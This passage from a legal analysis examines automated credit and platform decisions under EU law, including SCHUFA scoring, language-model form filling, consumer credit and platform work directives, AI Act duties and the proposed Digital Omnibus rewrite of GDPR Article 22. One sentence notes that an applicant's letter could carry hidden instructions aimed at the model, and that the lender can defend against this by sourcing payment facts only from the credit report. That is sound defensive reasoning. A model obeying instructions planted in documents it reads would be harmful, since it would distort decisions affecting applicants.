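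Some lenders evidently want more than the twelve criteria. mobiFlip's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The investigation found that SCHUFA has offered banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, and that some large customers can obtain extra data from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) is scathing about the damage to trust, but accepts that a bank must assess a €500,000 mortgage differently from a €5,000 loan.

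Hartmann (2026), in *Schufa*, reports that SCHUFA receives roughly 340,000 requests of all kinds every day. Banks request the mortgage score only about 300 times a week. The slow switch to the new score affects far more people than the mortgage score does. About a quarter of the companies that used the old industry scores had adopted the new one by March, and the others have until the end of 2028. SCHUFA expected about half of its customers to be using it by the end of 2026. Until the rest switch, a person can study their public score in detail while a bank uses an old one to decide. Hartmann notes that the four cases Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent back to Dresden in October also concern the old score.

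### A misread document can decide the case

Suppose Anna had missed only one payment, but her credit report mentioned it twice, once in a monthly table and once in a summary. If the model counted two missed payments, she would score 55 instead of 60 and the lender would wrongly refuse her, even though the points table is transparent.

Such errors add up across a form. If the model reads each of four facts correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 92% of forms (0.98⁴) will be correct. About 780 of 10,000 applicants would have at least one error in their form, though many of those errors would not change the outcome. The lender has to measure the real rate by comparing a random sample of forms with the documents. Even if it finds no errors in 300 forms, the true share of forms with errors could plausibly be as high as 1%.

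Anna is well placed to find mistakes, including omissions that a clerk would miss. If the model overlooks the payslip from her second job, every passage it quotes may still be accurate, but she will notice that some of her income is missing. She has less reason to report an error in her favour, so the lender still needs to check a sample itself.

Bias tests that change only the name in a file also become easier to interpret. A name should never affect how much rent someone pays, so any difference between the two forms is a mistake. The lender can also guard against hidden instructions in an applicant's letter by taking information about missed payments only from the credit report.

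### Fields that bring the opaque judgement back

If the lender adds a line for "reliability", worth up to 20 points, and lets the model fill it in from Anna's letter, she again faces a score without an explanation. If the model gives her 8, it can quote her apology for the missed payments as its source, but the quotation does not explain why the apology was worth 8 points and not 13. The line could also add more points than she lost for the missed payments.

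A lender can test a field by checking whether two clerks fill it in the same way from the same documents. They should nearly always agree on whether Anna has set up a direct debit, but will often disagree about how reliable she sounds. "Stable employment" falls in between until the lender defines it, for example as a permanent contract that began at least two years ago.

A precisely defined field can still be unfair. The meaning of "20 years at the same address" is clear, but a 22-year-old or someone who came to Germany five years ago can hardly have earned those points. The lender has to check how its scoring table affects different groups, just as it would with an opaque model.

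Exact fields also leave out much of the useful information in a letter. The lender could have a loan officer read the letters of everyone who scores between 50 and 59, where a fact the table does not cover is most likely to change the decision.

### Still a solely automated decision

A table that automatically refuses everyone below 60 points makes an automated decision, just as a language model would. The vzbv report applies the same reasoning to SCHUFA's new score, which still counts as an automated decision under Article 22 when it is decisive for a contract. Anna's lender still needs one of the three exceptions and must offer her human intervention. Having a clerk add up the points would not change that. If the clerk relies on the model's form without opening the documents, the form may itself be decisive under *SCHUFA*.

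But a real review would take much less time. The clerk can compare four facts with four passages in a few minutes and spend the rest of the time considering whether the table suits Anna's circumstances.

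## 2023 to 2026: how legislation adopts the rulings or would change them

If a clerk really reviews Anna's form, she loses the protection of Article 22 and, on the Austrian reading, her right to an explanation of the score. Three recent EU laws give people in her position rights that apply whether or not a decision is solely automated. A fourth law, still under negotiation, would make solely automated decisions easier to justify.

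### Consumer credit since 20 November 2026

The *Consumer Credit Directive* (2023) covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, and its rules apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18 concerns any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a clerk takes the final decision. Anna can then ask the lender for three things:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
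- a chance to give her point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

The consumer makes these demands of the lender, regardless of where the score came from or how strongly the lender drew on it. A lender that buys scores therefore needs a contract that requires the agency to supply the explanation.

The directive does not define a good explanation. But it uses the GDPR's idea of the "logic" involved, so judges will probably expect an explanation as true and intelligible as the one the Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

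Article 18 also limits what the lender may use. The information must be necessary, proportionate and about the applicant's finances. The lender may not use data the GDPR treats as sensitive or take information from social networks. Anna's letter is a problem because it mentions her hospital stay, which is health data. Read literally, the directive forbids a rule that excuses payments missed in hospital, even though the rule would help her. A court might let a loan officer consider the hospital stay if Anna raises it herself during the review. Giving a language model the whole letter would be harder to defend, because the lender can't be sure that the model ignores her illness.

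### Suspending a platform worker's account

The *Platform Work Directive* (2024) is stricter. It protects self-employed people as well as employees, and requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, including temporary blocks like those Uber's software imposed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

The platform must give its reviewers enough training and the authority to override the software, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. This protection would have helped the Polish job-centre advisers. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its automated systems affect workers, and involve the workers' representatives.

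Workers can ask for an explanation of any significant decision that software took or supported. If the platform suspends an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

The directive also bans platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional state and from inferring a worker's health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. A language model that reads a driver's complaint can easily infer that the driver is angry or ill, so a platform that uses one to manage drivers has to check that the model doesn't make such inferences.

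Unlike the GDPR, the two directives do not by themselves impose duties on private companies, so Anna cannot sue the lender on the basis of a directive alone. She needs a national law that implements it. If her country is late in passing one, judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she may be able to claim damages from the state.

### What the AI Act requires

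The EU's *AI Act* (2024) sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that rate people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help authorities decide on essential public benefits. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it.

| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Tell the deployer how accurate the system is, where it may fail and how to interpret its output |
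| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, declare it and maintain it |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people with authority, keep logs for at least six months, and tell people that the system is used in decisions about them |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to a person it seriously affects |

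A lender that builds its own scoring system on a general-purpose model may have both sets of duties. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. Even if Anna's lender wrote only a prompt and set a threshold, it would have to measure and document the resulting system's accuracy. The model's developer did not design it to rate borrowers and probably has no accuracy figures for that use.

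Neither Article 15 nor the courts set a numerical minimum for accuracy. But under the Act a deployer can compare the declared figures with its own results, which the judges in The Hague could not do with SyRI. Article 14 is less convincing because it treats automation bias as something an overseer can guard against by being aware of it, and the experiments with recruiters and bankers suggest that awareness is not enough.

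The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with how long a dispute can last. The Austrian dispute over a score from 2019 was still in court seven years later. A lender that deletes its logs after six months may comply with the Act but be unable to show what its clerk saw when refusing Anna.

A lender that uses the model only to read documents may avoid some of these duties. The Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk, but never systems that profile people. The lender could argue that a model is exempt if it only copies rent and income into a form. If the model also fills in a field for "reliability", it is evaluating Anna, which is profiling, and the exemption no longer applies.

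### The delay until December 2027

Lenders do not have to comply with most of this yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Negotiators met on 6 May 2026, and member states' ambassadors confirmed the deal a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). The new deadlines have been in force since July, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

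It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. The Commission originally proposed postponing the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so if the amendment keeps that structure, the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so it owes no explanation before then. Anna could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses in the Act's annex, which includes credit scoring. The wording of Article 86 supports her argument, although the lender's is consistent with the purpose of the delay.

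The answer matters less to Anna, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and for her loan she can use the *Consumer Credit Directive*. Article 86 would be more useful to a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had looked at a model's ranking, or to a benefit claimant whose file an official reviewed.

Even people entitled to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act may learn less than they would under *Dun & Bradstreet*. The Article requires an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. An employer might satisfy it by writing that a model ranked the applicant 150th and the recruiter read only the top 20 applications. The Article does not clearly require the employer to find out why the model gave that rank.

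### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The fourth law is the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify several EU laws, including the GDPR. The Commission's version of Article 22, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would replace the right not to face a solely automated decision with a list of three cases in which a company or authority may take one. These are the existing exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent.

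This change affects the rule's form more than its substance. The proposal allows automated decisions "only" in the listed cases, so it still prohibits the rest, as the current rule does according to the Court of Justice in *SCHUFA*. A lender could argue that Anna no longer has a personal right to enforce, but she would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, because the Commission did not change the paragraphs that grant them.

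The proposal's change to the contract exception is more important. It would allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by software alone. Anna could then no longer win by pointing out that a clerk could easily have read all the lender's applications.

It is not obvious what "necessary" would then mean. One answer, in the proposed recital, is that if several automated methods are equally effective, the company should use the less intrusive one. That could count against a language model. A short points table uses four facts about Anna and does not read her letter, so if it predicts defaults as well as the model does, the lender would have to use the table.

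### Why the Commission and business want the change

The Commission says it wants legal certainty. Its argument has some force, because a person could in theory make almost any decision that software now makes. If that possibility always ruled out the contract exception, the exception would be nearly useless, and an online lender that promises an answer within minutes could not know whether its service was lawful.

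But regulators never read the exception so strictly. The Article 29 Working Party asked only whether a less intrusive method would work just as well. The Commission could have put that test into the law. Instead, it proposed that a human decision should no longer count as an alternative in the comparison.

The package's wider aim is to cut costs. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029, a figure that covers far more than Article 22. The Commission told member states that it did not intend to weaken protection, according to a draft negotiating position from June (Council of the EU, 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*). Commissioner Michael McGrath repeated in November that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

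Business groups have mostly complained that member states are removing too much of the Commission's plan. The Swedish employers' federation considered these changes a step in entirely the wrong direction (Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the Council is shortening the law and lengthening its recitals, which gives regulators more power to decide what the law means.

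### What the critics say

The data protection authorities strongly opposed a narrower definition of personal data but were fairly restrained about Article 22. In their Joint Opinion 2/2026, they asked lawmakers to clarify the changes on automated decisions so that they would be "meaningful and legally sound", as the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* summarises it. The criticism is justified because the proposal keeps the word "necessary" while removing the most natural way to test necessity.

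EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards and treats the proposal as an attempt to weaken it. The privacy organisation noyb criticises the procedure in *AI* (2026), saying that the Commission fast-tracked the package without assessing its effect on fundamental rights.

noyb is most worried about another clause, which would let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. That clause would not by itself let a lender refuse Anna automatically. A lender needs a legal basis for processing her data and, separately, an exception from the prohibition in Article 22.

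The looser contract exception would let the lender refuse Anna without anyone looking at her file first, although she could still demand a review afterwards. A hurried clerk at the first stage may not have protected her much, given how readily reviewers follow a model. But a review on request protects only people who ask for one, and someone who needs money this week may go to a more expensive lender instead.

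### A limit on requests for information

Another amendment could affect Anna just as much. She obtains her explanation through the right of access, and the Commission wants to let companies refuse requests from people who abuse that right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Anna wants to know about her score because she wants a loan, and a lender could try to call that an abuse.

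The argument should fail, because the Court of Justice held that the main purpose of an explanation is to let people contest the decision. The authorities still want the risk removed, and say that a person's purpose should not define abuse. The Council's February draft refers instead to an "abusive intention" that the company can demonstrate. That wording is safer for Anna, because wanting to overturn a refusal is unlikely to count as abusive.

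### Three drafts of Article 22 in the Council

According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22 in the Council's first compromise, from February. EDRi welcomed this.

But the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, amends the article again, replacing all of it. The draft restores the words "right not to be subject to a decision", followed by the three exceptions, and repeats the existing safeguards and the stricter rule on sensitive data. For most purposes, this would leave the law unchanged.

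For the contract exception, however, the May and June drafts both appear to keep, at least in a recital, the idea that a company may automate a decision that a person could also take. If the final law states this only in a recital, the courts will have to decide how much weight to give it. The same question arose over Recital 71 and the right to an explanation, and it was disputed until 2025.

Ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October and adopted a mandate two weeks later. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the late changes to the text concerned trade secrets and small companies. This suggests that Article 22 did not delay the agreement, but it does not establish which version of the contract exception the mandate contains. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

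Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Negotiations can begin only when the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. National leaders had asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, so this one would miss that deadline. Until the law changes, Anna's lender has to follow the current Article 22.

### What a change to the GDPR cannot remove

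Some of the courts' demands come from the GDPR, which the EU can amend by ordinary legislation. Others come from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which EU legislation must respect, or from the European Convention on Human Rights, which the EU cannot amend.

| Demand | Legal basis | Could a change to the GDPR remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check a government's scoring system, or the law provides other safeguards (SyRI) | Article 8 of the Convention | No |
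| Reliable, non-discriminatory criteria and human re-examination in mass security screening (Opinion 1/15) | The Charter | No |
| A person can understand and challenge an authority's automated result in court (*Ligue des droits humains*) | Article 47 of the Charter | No |
| A person can see and correct data about them | Article 8 of the Charter, with details in the GDPR | Only the details |
| A ban on most solely automated decisions, including some bought scores (*SCHUFA*) | Article 22 of the GDPR | Yes |
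| An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied (*Dun & Bradstreet*) | Article 15 of the GDPR | Largely |

Legislation could change only part of the ruling on air passengers. The EU could delete the word "pre-determined" from the passenger data directive, which would remove the basis for excluding self-learning systems. But passengers would keep their right to an effective remedy, which legislation cannot remove, so an authority would still have to justify using a system whose results nobody can explain.

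Public authorities would therefore gain the least from a looser GDPR. A municipality that scores benefit claimants would still be bound by the Convention. In France, Italy and Germany, constitutional or administrative law would also still limit how authorities may use algorithms.

Anna's position against a private lender is weaker. The Charter gives her the right to have her data processed fairly and to see and correct it, but it does not mention automated decisions. The GDPR has always allowed some of them, so it is hard to argue that the Charter forbids them all. She might persuade a court that a right to see her data is worth little if nobody explains how the lender used it, but no ruling discussed here goes that far.

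A loan applicant's best protection against a weaker GDPR may be the Consumer Credit Directive. Even if lawmakers loosened the contract exception in the GDPR's Article 22, the national law that implements Article 18 of the directive would still require her lender to explain its decision, hear her views and review the decision. The Platform Work Directive gives platform workers similar protection. Where national law requires a person to decide on suspensions, a looser Article 22 would not let Uber's software suspend a driver. A tenant rejected because of an automated score can rely on neither directive, and would lose the most if Article 22 became weaker.
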